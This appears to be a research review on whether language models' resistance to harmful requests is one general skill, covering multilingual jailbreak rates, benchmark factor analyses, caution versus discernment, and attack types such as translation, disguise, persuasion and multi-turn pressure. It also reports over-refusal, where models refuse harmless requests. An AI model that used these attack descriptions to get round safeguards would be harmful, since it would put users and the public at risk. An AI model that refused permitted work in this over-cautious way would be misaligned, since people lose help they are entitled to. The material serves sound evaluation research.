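Other studies find a mixture of shared and individual weaknesses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that models from several developers protect racial and religious groups more reliably than disabled people, probably because the training data contain fewer examples of attacks on disability. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026), jailbreak success rates across topics were correlated for most pairs of small models (0.69 to 0.97), but Phi-3.5-mini did not correlate well with any of the others. These correlations are uncertain because they rest on only five topics. *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which tested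 assistants on spoken requests, found that Muse Spark 1.2 had a low rate of unsafe answers overall but was disproportionately weak on psychological harm.

Data from Zhang and colleagues show the same mixture. They measured how closely the configurations agreed on which categories were hardest and found a Kendall's W of 0.465, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. Nearly all the configurations were safest on requests for personal information, but the middle half of the configurations spanned ten of the 18 places in their ranking of fraud. Some of this disagreement must be noise, since most categories had safety rates within a few points of one another. These studies suggest a strong general factor across topics, but with enough variation that a buyer who cares about one topic should test that topic.

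### Separating language from robustness

A model may give more harmful answers in Swahili because it is less robust there, because the questions are harder to recognise as harmful, or because somebody translated them badly. Zhang and colleagues tried to separate such causes by extending the two-parameter model:

P = σ(a[(θ + δ) − (b + γ + τ)])

P is the chance of a safe answer, and a is again the prompt's discrimination. The other terms are:

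- θ, the model's general robustness
- b, the prompt's difficulty in English
- γ, the extra difficulty of a language, which is the same for all models and prompts
- τ, the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language
- δ, one model's own strength or weakness in one language.

In English, γ, τ and δ are zero. For example, a model with θ = 1.3 responds safely 91% of the time in English to a prompt with a = 1 and b = −1. If γ is 0.2 and δ is −0.3 in Swahili, the rate falls to 86%. If τ is also 1.5 for that prompt, the rate falls to 57%.

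The data alone can't separate γ from τ, because raising a language's γ by 1 and lowering all of its τ values by 1 would leave the predictions unchanged. Zhang and colleagues therefore chose 40 anchor prompts whose difficulty seemed most stable across languages and kept their τ values near zero. The split between γ and τ is approximate because the anchors' difficulty was only approximately stable.

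Most of the variation in τ came from differences between individual prompts. Language and harm category together explained only 8.2% of it. Some of the largest values came from mistranslations, such as a Bengali translation that turned a question about hot-wiring a car into one about heating a car.

The study also provides evidence that largely the same prompts draw unsafe answers from all five developers' models. Zhang and colleagues left out one developer's models at a time and predicted their answers from how often the other developers' models had answered each prompt safely in each language. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a prediction ranks a random safe answer above a random unsafe one, so 0.5 is guessing. The AUC averaged 0.863, slightly better than the full item response model's 0.834.

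### Models that are weakest in English

Early studies found that safety training worked best in English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into low-resource languages, which have little text available for training. Translation raised the share of prompts that got past a widely used model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. The problem persists in some models. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reports that three models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

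But 22 of the 61 configurations that Zhang and colleagues tested were most vulnerable in English. xAI's Grok models gave unsafe answers 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Leaving out answers that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than one percentage point, so failure to understand Bengali doesn't explain the gap. Zhang and colleagues have no firm explanation, but the pattern differs between developers, which may reflect different training choices.

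The reversal requires δ, a separate adjustment for each model in each language. If models differed only in general robustness, θ, roughly the same languages would be hardest for all of them. General robustness has the larger influence, with a standard deviation of 0.70 against 0.38 for δ, but a buyer can't use it to predict whether a model will be safer in English or Bengali.

Comprehension does matter in other cases. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), requests for harmful instructions succeeded 12% of the time in Yoruba and 27% in English. Yet the models refused only 12% of the time in Yoruba, compared with 52% in English. They gave fewer harmful answers in Yoruba mainly because they understood less, which would have looked like robustness in a factor analysis of attack success rates.

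### When the attack changes the order

*ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' responses in English and Korean on 1,235 national-security and public-safety tasks. When asked directly, five closed models complied 4.5 percentage points less often in Korean than in English, while five open models complied 6.0 points more often. When the requests used jailbreak tactics such as role-play and emotional appeals, 12 of the 14 models, including most of the open ones, gave less harmful answers in Korean.

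Lee and colleagues suggest that the tactics worked less well in translation because their writers had refined them in English against American models. Greater caution also explains part of the difference, since some models refused up to twice as many harmless requests in Korean. However, most models' answers were less harmful in Korean even when they didn't refuse.

Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025), in *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, found a sharper reversal in six models and ten languages. With plain requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 6% of the time in English and 50% in Telugu. When Atil and colleagues rewrote the requests as logical formulas, the rates were 74% in English and 40% in Telugu. The Telugu rate may have been lower only because the model struggled to follow the formulas and gave unusable answers, which they did not count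 as unsafe.

That explanation doesn't cover all the results. An automatically optimised jailbreak prompt succeeded against GPT-4o 15% of the time in English and 82% in Bengali, while plain requests succeeded 4% of the time in English and 8% in Bengali. Against Qwen2.5-7B, the same attack succeeded more often in English (99%) than in Bengali (86%). *Minionese*, a benchmark in 18 languages, also found that patterns of weakness differed depending on how the language was altered, such as by mixing two languages or changing the script.

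A model's results on plain requests in several languages are therefore a poor guide to where a jailbreak will work best.

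## Refusal across eight safety benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues found their single factor in answers to harmful questions that differed only in topic and language. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared eight safety tests on a much wider range of models and found that one factor was not enough. The apparent conflict between these results may not be real, because some of the eight tests measure something other than the refusal of harmful requests.

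### The tests

Five of the benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests. AdvBench consists of 520 plain requests. HarmBench mixes direct requests with requests set inside a longer scenario. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* describes SORRY-Bench as 450 requests spread evenly over 45 topics. Do-Not-Answer covers 61 specific harms, and *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) lists harmful medical advice among them. The Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB), by Galisai and colleagues, disguises harmful requests as exercises in interpretation.

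The other three tests have different aims. OR-Bench-Hard comes from *OR-Bench* (2024), a collection of 80,000 harmless requests that look harmful, and a model scores by answering them. TruthfulQA contains questions that many people answer with a common misconception. Health-ORSC, by Zhang, Huang and colleagues, contains health requests near the line between acceptable and harmful.

### From single answers to factors

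Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave each prompt once to 192 chat models from 36 developers, ranging from open models with a billion parameters to versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. They dropped the prompts on which every model got the same score, which left 5,067. The factor analysis used the 134 models that had a valid score on all the remaining prompts.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues first fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each test separately, which gave each of the 134 language models eight values of θ, one per test. They then ran a factor analysis on these values, choosing the loadings that best reproduced the correlations between tests and allowing the factors to correlate with one another.

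The first stage can easily go wrong because there are many prompts and few models. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that AI benchmark data often differ from the human test data for which statisticians developed the standard methods. With few models, a prompt can perfectly separate strong models from weak ones by luck, and its estimated discrimination then grows without limit. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked for this by splitting the models randomly into two halves and fitting each half separately. The 25 AdvBench prompts with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Adding a penalty for extreme values raised this to 68%.

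Giving each test a single θ also assumes that each test measures one thing. This is roughly true of HarmBench. When Stewart and colleagues left out the copyright prompts, a model with separate traits for direct requests and requests in a scenario still predicted hidden answers better than a one-trait model in all five trials. But the gain was small, with the average probability given to each actual answer rising from about 74.6% to 75.7%.

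Copyright prompts, which ask for protected text, made a bigger difference. Resistance to them correlated at only 0.45 with resistance to direct requests, probably because a model can't reproduce a text it hasn't memorised. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 HarmBench prompts, about as many as remain when the copyright ones are removed, so this problem probably doesn't affect their results.

### Three factors, or at least two

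One factor explained 47% of the variance in the table and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, but their CFI of 0.88 fell short of the usual threshold of 0.95. Three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose the three-factor solution and named the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

| Test | Factor | Scoring method | Prompts |
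|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusal strictness | Language model | 296 |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusal strictness | Fine-tuned language model | 438 |
| AHB | Refusal strictness | Language model | 676 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Refusal strictness (reversed) | Language model | 1,318 |
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Similarity to reference answers | 817 |
| Do-Not-Answer | Truthfulness | Classifier | 802 |
| AdvBench | Contextual harm | Phrase matching | 520 |
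| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | Phrase matching | 200 |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, so they ranked the models in nearly the same order. OR-Bench-Hard loaded on the same factor in reverse, and its correlations with those two were between −0.67 and −0.77. Models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often, so the three scores would partly cancel out in an average. Refusal strictness was almost uncorrelated with truthfulness (0.01) but correlated fairly strongly with contextual harm (0.65). Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say they "eyeballed" the loading patterns to name the factors.

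The reversal appears in some studies but not others. Zhang, Huang and colleagues report that the original OR-Bench study also found it, with a correlation of 0.878 between models' safety scores and their over-refusal rates. However, *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found essentially no correlation (−0.099) between harmful compliance and over-refusal in 72 models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) found that performance on the harmless prompts in a jailbreak benchmark was more closely associated with general reasoning than with safety. Whether stricter models also over-refuse more therefore seems to depend on the prompts.

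The two-stage method doesn't let a prompt from one test depend on a trait that belongs to another. To check whether this restriction had produced the result, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also fitted statistical models with one to four traits directly to the individual scores, letting every prompt depend on every trait. They estimated the prompts' parameters from four fifths of the language models and tested the predictions on the remaining fifth, repeating this until each fifth had been tested.

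| Traits | Gain in held-out log-likelihood | Average probability of each answer | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 66.0% | 582,104 |
| 2 | 14,718 | 67.4% | 570,869 |
| 3 | 6,794 | 68.1% | 573,025 |
| 4 | 2,286 | 68.4% | 582,976 |

The third column converts the held-out log-likelihood into an average probability per answer. BIC is lowest with two traits, but held-out prediction keeps improving as more are added, by less each time. This fits Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' cautious conclusion that there are at least two factors.

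The improvement per answer looks tiny because an answer depends largely on the prompt's difficulty, which the one-trait model already includes. Over some 677,000 answers, the improvement is still far too large to be luck, but it may come from something other than separate skills. Alibaba supplied 36 of the original 192 models, and many of the others were also closely related. If Alibaba's models share some quirk, an extra trait can capture it and then help to predict the answers of any Alibaba model in the test group. Holding out all of a developer's models together, instead of holding out models at random, would show how much of the gain comes from similarities among related models.

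### Truthfulness is not refusal

A model can refuse every harmful request and still repeat the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains. The truthfulness factor therefore shows that safety, as these eight tests define it, involves more than one skill, but it doesn't show that refusal itself does.

Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusal, but it correlates at 0.52 with TruthfulQA and loads on a factor that is practically unrelated to refusal strictness. If it really measured refusal of harmful requests, this would be a serious problem for the idea that refusal is a single trait, because two refusal tests would be ranking models in largely unrelated ways.

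A likelier explanation is that many Do-Not-Answer prompts don't strictly call for a refusal. When somebody asks for dubious medical advice, a model can respond safely by correcting a mistake or recommending a doctor, and a well-informed model will do this better. This is a guess, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues don't discuss why the two tests belong together. One could test it by comparing the prompts that call for a flat refusal with those that call for a correction.

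### The two phrase-matched tests

The contextual harm factor matters most to whether refusal is one skill, because both of its tests concern refusals. They are also the only two of the eight tests that use phrase matching, which looks for stock refusal phrases in the answer. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues list the scoring methods but do not consider whether this shared method might explain the factor.

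Phrase matching could produce such a factor. Suppose two models turn down the same harmful requests, but one always says "I can't help with that" while the other changes the subject to something safe. A language model acting as judge would give both full marks. Phrase matching would lower the second model's scores on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, but not on the other tests. Across many models, such differences in wording would make the two phrase-matched scores rise and fall together for a reason unrelated to how readily the models give harmful help.

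Health-ORSC shows how much phrase matching can miss. On the hardest prompts, the phrase matcher counted only 6.9% of responses from Meditron-7B, a medical model, as refusals. But when Zhang, Huang and colleagues had another language model grade the responses, fewer than 10% gave even a partial answer. Most of the responses were neither recognised refusals nor useful answers.

The content of the tests also suggests that scoring explains the pairing. AdvBench's requests are plain and have no particular context, so if content explained the pairing, AdvBench should load with SORRY-Bench. HarmBench includes requests set in a context, but it loads on refusal strictness. If two of the eight tests had paired at random, the chance of getting the two phrase-matched ones would have been 1 in 28. That figure is only suggestive, since nobody predicted the pairing.

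Health-ORSC was built by rewriting harmful health prompts as harmless ones, to measure how often models refuse unnecessarily. A model should therefore score by answering, as on OR-Bench-Hard. Yet the contextual harm factor correlates positively with refusal strictness, which suggests that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues counted refusals as successes. If they used the harmless prompts, their "contextual harm" factor partly measures over-refusal of health questions, though the name makes more sense if they used the original harmful prompts.

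The factor may still be partly real, since the correlation of 0.58 between AdvBench and Health-ORSC could have more than one cause. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could rescore both tests with a language model as judge. If AdvBench then grouped with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, this study would offer little evidence that refusing harmful requests takes more than one trait.

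### Requests in disguise

AHB is the only one of the eight tests devoted to an attack type. Galisai and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing harmful prompts in five styles. Three language models judged each answer by majority vote. The attack success rate on the rewritten prompts ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash.

Galisai and colleagues concluded that current safety training generalizes weakly, because disguised requests succeeded much more often on average than plain ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that AHB loads on the same factor as HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which looks like good generalization. Both can be right. Disguise makes almost every model much less safe, but the models that are better than average at refusing ordinary harmful requests also tend to be better than average at refusing disguised ones. This tendency is the most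 useful result in the study for the correlation claim.

AHB doesn't fit the first factor as neatly as HarmBench does. Its correlation with TruthfulQA is −0.56, but the correlation would be close to zero if AHB depended only on refusal strictness and TruthfulQA only on truthfulness, since those two factors are nearly unrelated. Something else must make models that do well on TruthfulQA do worse on AHB. Perhaps better-informed models are also better at working out what a disguised request is asking for, and then supply it.

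Nor will just any test of plain requests predict how a model handles disguised ones. These are the success rates for three developers in Galisai and colleagues' data, with the plain figures worked out from the reported increases:

| Developer | Plain requests | Disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | about 3% | 17% |
| MiniMax | under 1% | 29% |
| Moonshot AI | about 2% | 74% |

Anthropic's models did slightly worse than the others on plain requests and far better on disguised ones. The plain requests were so easy that developers' models differed by only a few answers. HarmBench is more useful for prediction because it is hard enough to separate the models. In Stewart and colleagues' data, the average model passed only 67% of HarmBench items.

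### Reconciling one factor with three

In Zhang and colleagues' table, each column was a harm topic. The kind of request, the judge and the desired response stayed the same throughout, so they could not have found a truthfulness factor or a phrase-matching factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a whole test for each column, with its own judge and sometimes its own definition of a good response. Each test averaged over many topics, so they could not have found a separate factor for weapons or fraud.

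Their findings about topics and tests are compatible. The AHB results suggest that the general factor across topics persists when requests are disguised. Across Galisai and colleagues' 31 models, success rates for disguised requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons correlate at about 0.93 with those for a broad group of other topics, including violent crime, defamation and hate.

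The studies also mean different things by "safety". For Zhang and colleagues it meant not giving a harmful answer to a harmful question, so a model that refused everything would have got a perfect score. They had GPT-5.2 rate their 315 questions, and it classed 45 as harmless or mostly harmless. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also rewarded true answers and, on OR-Bench-Hard, willingness to answer harmless requests. This broader definition unsurprisingly needs more factors.

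The choice of models matters too. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the Grok configurations gave unsafe answers between 5.3% and 28.1% of the time, while no configuration from another developer exceeded 11.8%. A family that does badly on nearly every topic raises all the correlations between topics and so strengthens the first factor. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a more varied set of models, so more kinds of difference could appear.

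Finally, the two teams used different criteria. Zhang and colleagues counted tests as one-dimensional if the eigenvalue ratio passed 3. In the eight-test study, the first factor explained 47% of the variance and the second added 22 points, so the ratio was only about 2. Without TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, the other six tests have two factors that correlate at 0.65, with four tests on one and two on the other. If all the loadings were 0.8 in size, the ratio for these six tests would be about 3.8, and they would count as one-dimensional by Zhang and colleagues' rule despite having two factors.

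Together, the studies make it quite likely that refusal has a strong general factor, at least across harm topics and for requests in a literary disguise. They provide much less evidence about other attack types. None of the eight tests is devoted to persuasion, authority pretexts, format attacks or multi-turn pressure. SORRY-Bench includes versions of its requests in code and in other languages, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues probably left those out, since the 438 prompts they used are about the size of its basic set.

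## What the shared factor could be: skill, caution, capability or effort

If resistance to different attack types does rise and fall together across models, there are at least four possible reasons.

| Explanation | What varies between models | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Discernment | The ability to recognise a harmful request however the user puts it | Models that resist more attacks don't refuse more harmless requests |
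| Caution | The readiness to refuse anything suspicious | Models that resist more attacks also refuse more harmless requests |
| Capability | General knowledge and reasoning | Resistance follows scores on ordinary ability tests |
| Effort | How much work the developer put into safety | Resistance follows the developer, with gaps wherever the developer did little work |

Only discernment is a single skill at refusing harmful requests. Caution, capability and effort can produce the same correlations even if a model needs a separate skill for each attack type.

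### Caution

Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate skill from caution. Landy describes it in *Signal Detection Theory* as the main model for experiments on the senses. A person listening for a faint tone may report it often because they hear well or because they readily say yes, and the theory provides a separate estimate of each.

For refusal, the theory assumes that each request has a level of suspicion and that the model refuses when the level passes a threshold, c. The levels for harmless requests form a bell curve centred on 0, and those for harmful requests form one centred on d′, both with a standard deviation of 1. A larger d′ means that the model is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, then

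share of harmful requests refused = Φ(d′ − c)

share of harmless requests refused = Φ(−c)

Here are two models with the same refusal rate for harmful requests:

| | d′ | c | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Discerning model | 3 | 1.5 | 93% | 7% |

A test of only harmful requests can't distinguish these models. Adding attacks may not help either, because a disguise that makes harmful requests look one unit less suspicious would lower both models' refusal rates to 69%.

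A shared threshold can also produce a factor without any shared skill. Suppose models' d′ for persuasion is unrelated to their d′ for encoding, but each model has the same threshold for both attack types, and the threshold's standard deviation across models is twice that of either d′. If we convert the refusal rates back into units of suspicion with the inverse of Φ, resistance to persuasion would correlate with resistance to encoding at 2² / (2² + 1²) = 0.8. A factor analysis of harmful requests would find one strong factor reflecting caution.

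Real models can differ in this way. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, gave 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests to 17 open models that accept both images and text. They ran five of the models with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. Three settings had almost the same refusal rate for harmful requests when no image was attached:

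| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 90.7% | 22.9% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.5 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 90.1% | 63.5% | 0.9 |

Across all 22 settings, the rankings by harmful and by harmless refusals correlate at about 0.80, while d′ values from the same rates have almost no relation to harmful refusals (about −0.2). Ranking these models by how many harmful requests they refused would therefore mostly rank them by caution. Over-refusal's reversed loading in the eight-benchmark study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also suggests this. But nine of the 22 settings are Qwen models. The harmless requests also came from OR-Bench-Hard, where they all sound risky, so the relation may be weaker for ordinary requests.

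Caution can also change while the model stays the same. Zhang, Feng and colleagues attached a blank white image to every request, which clearly shifted the threshold in 17 of the 22 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. With the image, Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking refused 89.2% of harmful requests, up from 71.0%, but it also refused 23.0% of harmless ones, up from 5.8%, so the first increase shouldn't be read as a big safety improvement.

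System prompts, the standing instructions that a developer puts before a conversation, have a similar effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested 13 models with eight kinds of system prompt. All 13 had a lower threshold for refusing with prompts that stressed refusing than with prompts that stressed answering. At a typical d′ of 2.4, the average difference corresponds to a rise in refusals from about 74% to 82% of harmful requests, and from about 4% to 7% of harmless ones. The prompts had smaller and less consistent effects on d′.

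Caution is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Gupta and Tanwisuth also found that d′ differed greatly between models. Once the effects of the prompts were removed, the choice of model accounted for 91% of the remaining variation in d′ and 94% of that in the threshold. The absolute values of d′ are hard to compare because the three most advanced models answered at most 30 requests each, while the others answered 850.

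To separate caution from skill for a particular attack type, researchers need to test harmless requests that use the same technique. If a model refuses few plain harmless requests but many that use role-play, its resistance to role-play attacks comes partly from a tendency to refuse role-play in general.

### Capability

More capable models might recognise harm better in every form. The best-known study of this idea is *Safetywashing* (2024), in which Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than general ability. It is now mostly of historical interest, because its models date from 2024 or earlier. They standardised the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ability tests, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. Each model's capability score was the weighted sum of these scores that varied most between models (the first principal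 component), which captured 70.8% of the variance. They then correlated the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a summary of the work, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. For example, MT-Bench, which rates how well a model handles conversations, had a correlation of 0.79. The danger is that a company could present an ordinary gain in ability as progress on safety.

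Jailbreak resistance, by contrast, was negatively correlated with capability. The correlation was −0.31 for human-written jailbreaks, −0.43 for attacks written by another language model and −0.28 for automatically optimised strings of text, so more capable models tended to be somewhat easier to jailbreak. Capability could still make scores on these tests rise and fall together, but only slightly. As with factor loadings, the correlation that capability alone would produce between two tests is the product of their correlations with capability, at most 0.43 × 0.31 ≈ 0.13.

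These figures describe a particular set of models. If the developers of the most capable models later did more safety training than other developers, capability and resistance would become positively correlated even if neither affected the other.

Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) used a larger set of 100 open models, all released by March 2025. Ai2 fitted an item response model with several traits to more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without telling the program what each benchmark was for. Two main traits emerged, and they emerged again each time Ai2 repeated the analysis. Ai2 called them general reasoning and safety. These are some of the correlations between benchmark scores and the two traits. Ai2's table has negative safety correlations for the refusal tests, so the safety column here has the opposite signs throughout, and a positive number means that higher scores go with safer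 behaviour:

| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 0.27 | 0.91 |
| Do-Anything-Now (role-play jailbreaks) | 0.20 | 0.88 |
| StrongReject | −0.16 | 0.84 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |

This is good evidence that the factor shared by the refusal tests isn't general ability. If the reasoning and safety traits are unrelated, reasoning contributes only 0.32 × 0.27 ≈ 0.09 to the correlation between HarmBench and JailbreakTrigger, while the safety trait contributes 0.90 × 0.91 ≈ 0.82. But the safety trait could still be discernment, caution or effort. XSTest provides weak evidence against pure caution, because the whole test correlates at 0.53 with the safety trait even though about half of its items reward answering harmless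 requests. A more cautious model would do worse on those items and better on the rest.

Capability has a much larger effect among small models, and the direction of the effect depends on the attack. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models with up to 5 billion parameters. They compared attack success rates with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge:

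| Kind of request | Correlation between MMLU score and attack success |
|---|---|
| Direct harmful request | −0.71 |
| Crescendo (multi-turn pressure) | +0.54 |
| SimpleAdaptive (elaborate template with an optimised ending) | +0.55 |

Among these models, the more knowledgeable ones were better at refusing direct requests but more vulnerable to the other two attacks, probably because a complicated attack only works if the model can follow it. MobiLlama-0.5B gave harmful answers to 53% of direct requests but to only 1.4% of Crescendo conversations. The model families that seemed to resist complex attacks best also gave the least relevant answers to them, which suggests that they had lost track of what the attacker wanted.

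Capability can therefore make one trait look like several. By the same product rule, capability alone would produce a correlation of −0.71 × 0.54 ≈ −0.38 between the success rates of direct requests and Crescendo in these models, and the actual correlation is about −0.3. A factor analysis might treat resisting the two attacks as opposed skills, when the weakest models just don't understand one of them. The same thing happens with agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026), attacks on the smallest agent succeeded 0.1% of the time, but that agent could complete only 10.2% of its ordinary tasks.

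Among larger models, which can understand most attacks, capability seems only weakly related to resistance. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition with 1.8 million attempts to get 22 advanced models to break their instructions. More capable models were slightly more robust, with big exceptions such as o3-mini and o4-mini, which had similar ability but quite different attack success rates. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, also found only a weak correlation in 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was highly capable and had the highest attack success rate, 8.5%, while Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest, 0.5%. This study covered only prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. Many of the attacks in the earlier competition were also of this kind, and refusing a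 user's harmful request may work differently.

These correlations all come from comparing models that also differ in training. OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) avoids this problem by testing one model, o1-preview, and varying how much computation it could use for reasoning. Forty people attacked it without knowing which of five compute levels it was set to, and it was clearly easiest to break at the lowest. More reasoning can therefore help a model already trained to refuse harmful requests, but this doesn't show that a more capable model will be safer without safety training.

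### Developer effort

In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute argues that robustness has improved mainly because developers invested in it, and much less because models got smarter. His team looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get a model to give harmful help over many exchanges, and has found one for every model it has tested. One model took about ten minutes to break, while another released six months later took more than seven hours. Davies compares this with the 2025 competition, where robustness rose only modestly with scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions.

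Davies also points to a model that took about five hours to break on requests for help with biological misuse, but about ten minutes on other harmful topics. General intelligence can't easily explain this thirtyfold gap, but a developer's decision to concentrate safeguards on biology can.

The times are rough evidence, as Davies acknowledges. The team already knew the public attack it used on the model that took ten minutes to break, so the comparison depends partly on which attacks the team had ready. Some of the investment also went into separate classifiers, which don't change the model's own refusals.

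Wang and colleagues tested three small reasoning models of the same size. One learned from DeepSeek-R1's answers and had an average attack success rate of 28.9% across 12 methods. The other two learned from the same family of models, but their training data included reasoning about safety, and their rates were 6.7% and 1.6%. Size can't explain these differences, but caution might. Wang and colleagues assessed the answers for harmfulness, variety and fluency but did not measure over-refusal, so they can't rule that out.

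Developers' effort can produce a strong shared factor even if every skill is separate, as in the example of the three developers with different budgets. If effort is the cause, the correlation between attack types should be weaker among models whose developers worked equally hard. It also shouldn't extend to attack types that nobody has trained against, unless training against one type also helps against others.

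Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench. After matching for overall resistance, the two groups still differed on 13 of 398 prompts. When Stewart and colleagues instead matched the models separately for resistance to direct requests, requests set in a longer scenario and copyright requests, the groups still differed on only one prompt. This fits the idea that the two developers' models have different strengths across kinds of request, though the separate matching could also have hidden real differences.

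Closed models passed 78% of the time on average and open models 51%, but the same check found no particular prompts on which either group stood out relative to its overall performance. A general difference in effort, caution or discernment would produce this pattern.

### What would be left for discernment

If caution, capability and effort don't fully account for the correlations, the remainder is evidence for discernment. A partial correlation estimates how closely two scores, x and y, are related among models with the same value of a third, z:

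r(xy, given z) = (r_xy − r_xz · r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

The correlations reported by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues allow a rough test. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlate at 0.89 with each other, and at −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, on which a model scores by answering harmless requests. The formula gives

(0.89 − 0.67 × 0.77) / √[(1 − 0.67²)(1 − 0.77²)] ≈ 0.79

Most of the correlation therefore remains after controlling for over-refusal, which gives some support to the idea of a general skill. But OR-Bench-Hard measures the threshold imperfectly, so some of the remaining 0.79 probably still reflects caution. The calculation also doesn't control for capability or effort, and neither HarmBench nor SORRY-Bench's basic set tests resistance to a range of disguises.

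None of the main studies controls for all three alternatives, and there doesn't appear to be another that does:

| Study | Caution | Capability | Developer | Several attack types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and Tanwisuth | Yes | No | No | No |
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | Partly | No | No | No |
| Ai2 | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Stewart and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No |

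A better study would give many models harmful and harmless requests in every disguise and calculate a separate d′ for each attack type. It would leave out models that can't understand a particular disguise, adjust the d′ values for general ability, and compare models from the same developer. If a model's d′ for persuasion still predicted its d′ for encoding, discernment would be the best remaining explanation.

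Even this study could control for too much, because a developer's effort may be what gives a model discernment. If a company's training taught its models to recognise harm in any form, adjusting for the developer would remove much of the skill the researchers were trying to detect. Only a training experiment can show whether effort builds one general skill or many separate ones.

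## Persuasion, authority, format and other attack types compared

Studies that test several models against several attack types give the most direct evidence on whether refusal is one skill, mainly by showing whether the models rank in the same order for each attack type.

Many studies of attack types answer a slightly different question, which is what works best against each model. These are attack success rates for two invented models:

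| | Persuasion | Format attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 60% | 50% |
| Second model | 20% | 30% |

Persuasion works better than format attacks on the first model, and the reverse is true of the second, so it is fair to say they have different weak points. But the first model is easier to break with either type of attack, so a buyer could still rank the two by a single score.

### Persuasion

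In the largest experiment on persuasion, Lennart Meincke and colleagues at Wharton's Generative AI Labs held 126,000 conversations in which they asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for help with controlled substances such as opioids, stimulants and anabolic steroids. Some requests used tactics described by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, including authority, social proof (other people do it) and unity (a shared identity). According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, the models complied 35.3% of the time without a tactic and 51.3% of the time with one, which almost doubles the odds.

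The effect was sometimes much larger than the average rise of 16 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied with one steroid request 6% of the time when it supposedly came from a stranger and 66% when it supposedly came from a close relative. Other combinations of model, tactic and request must therefore have had far smaller effects.

Persuasion worked on all three models, which is consistent with a weakness that language models share. But three models are too few to rank, and pooled rates can't show whether the model most vulnerable to appeals to family is also the most vulnerable to appeals to authority.

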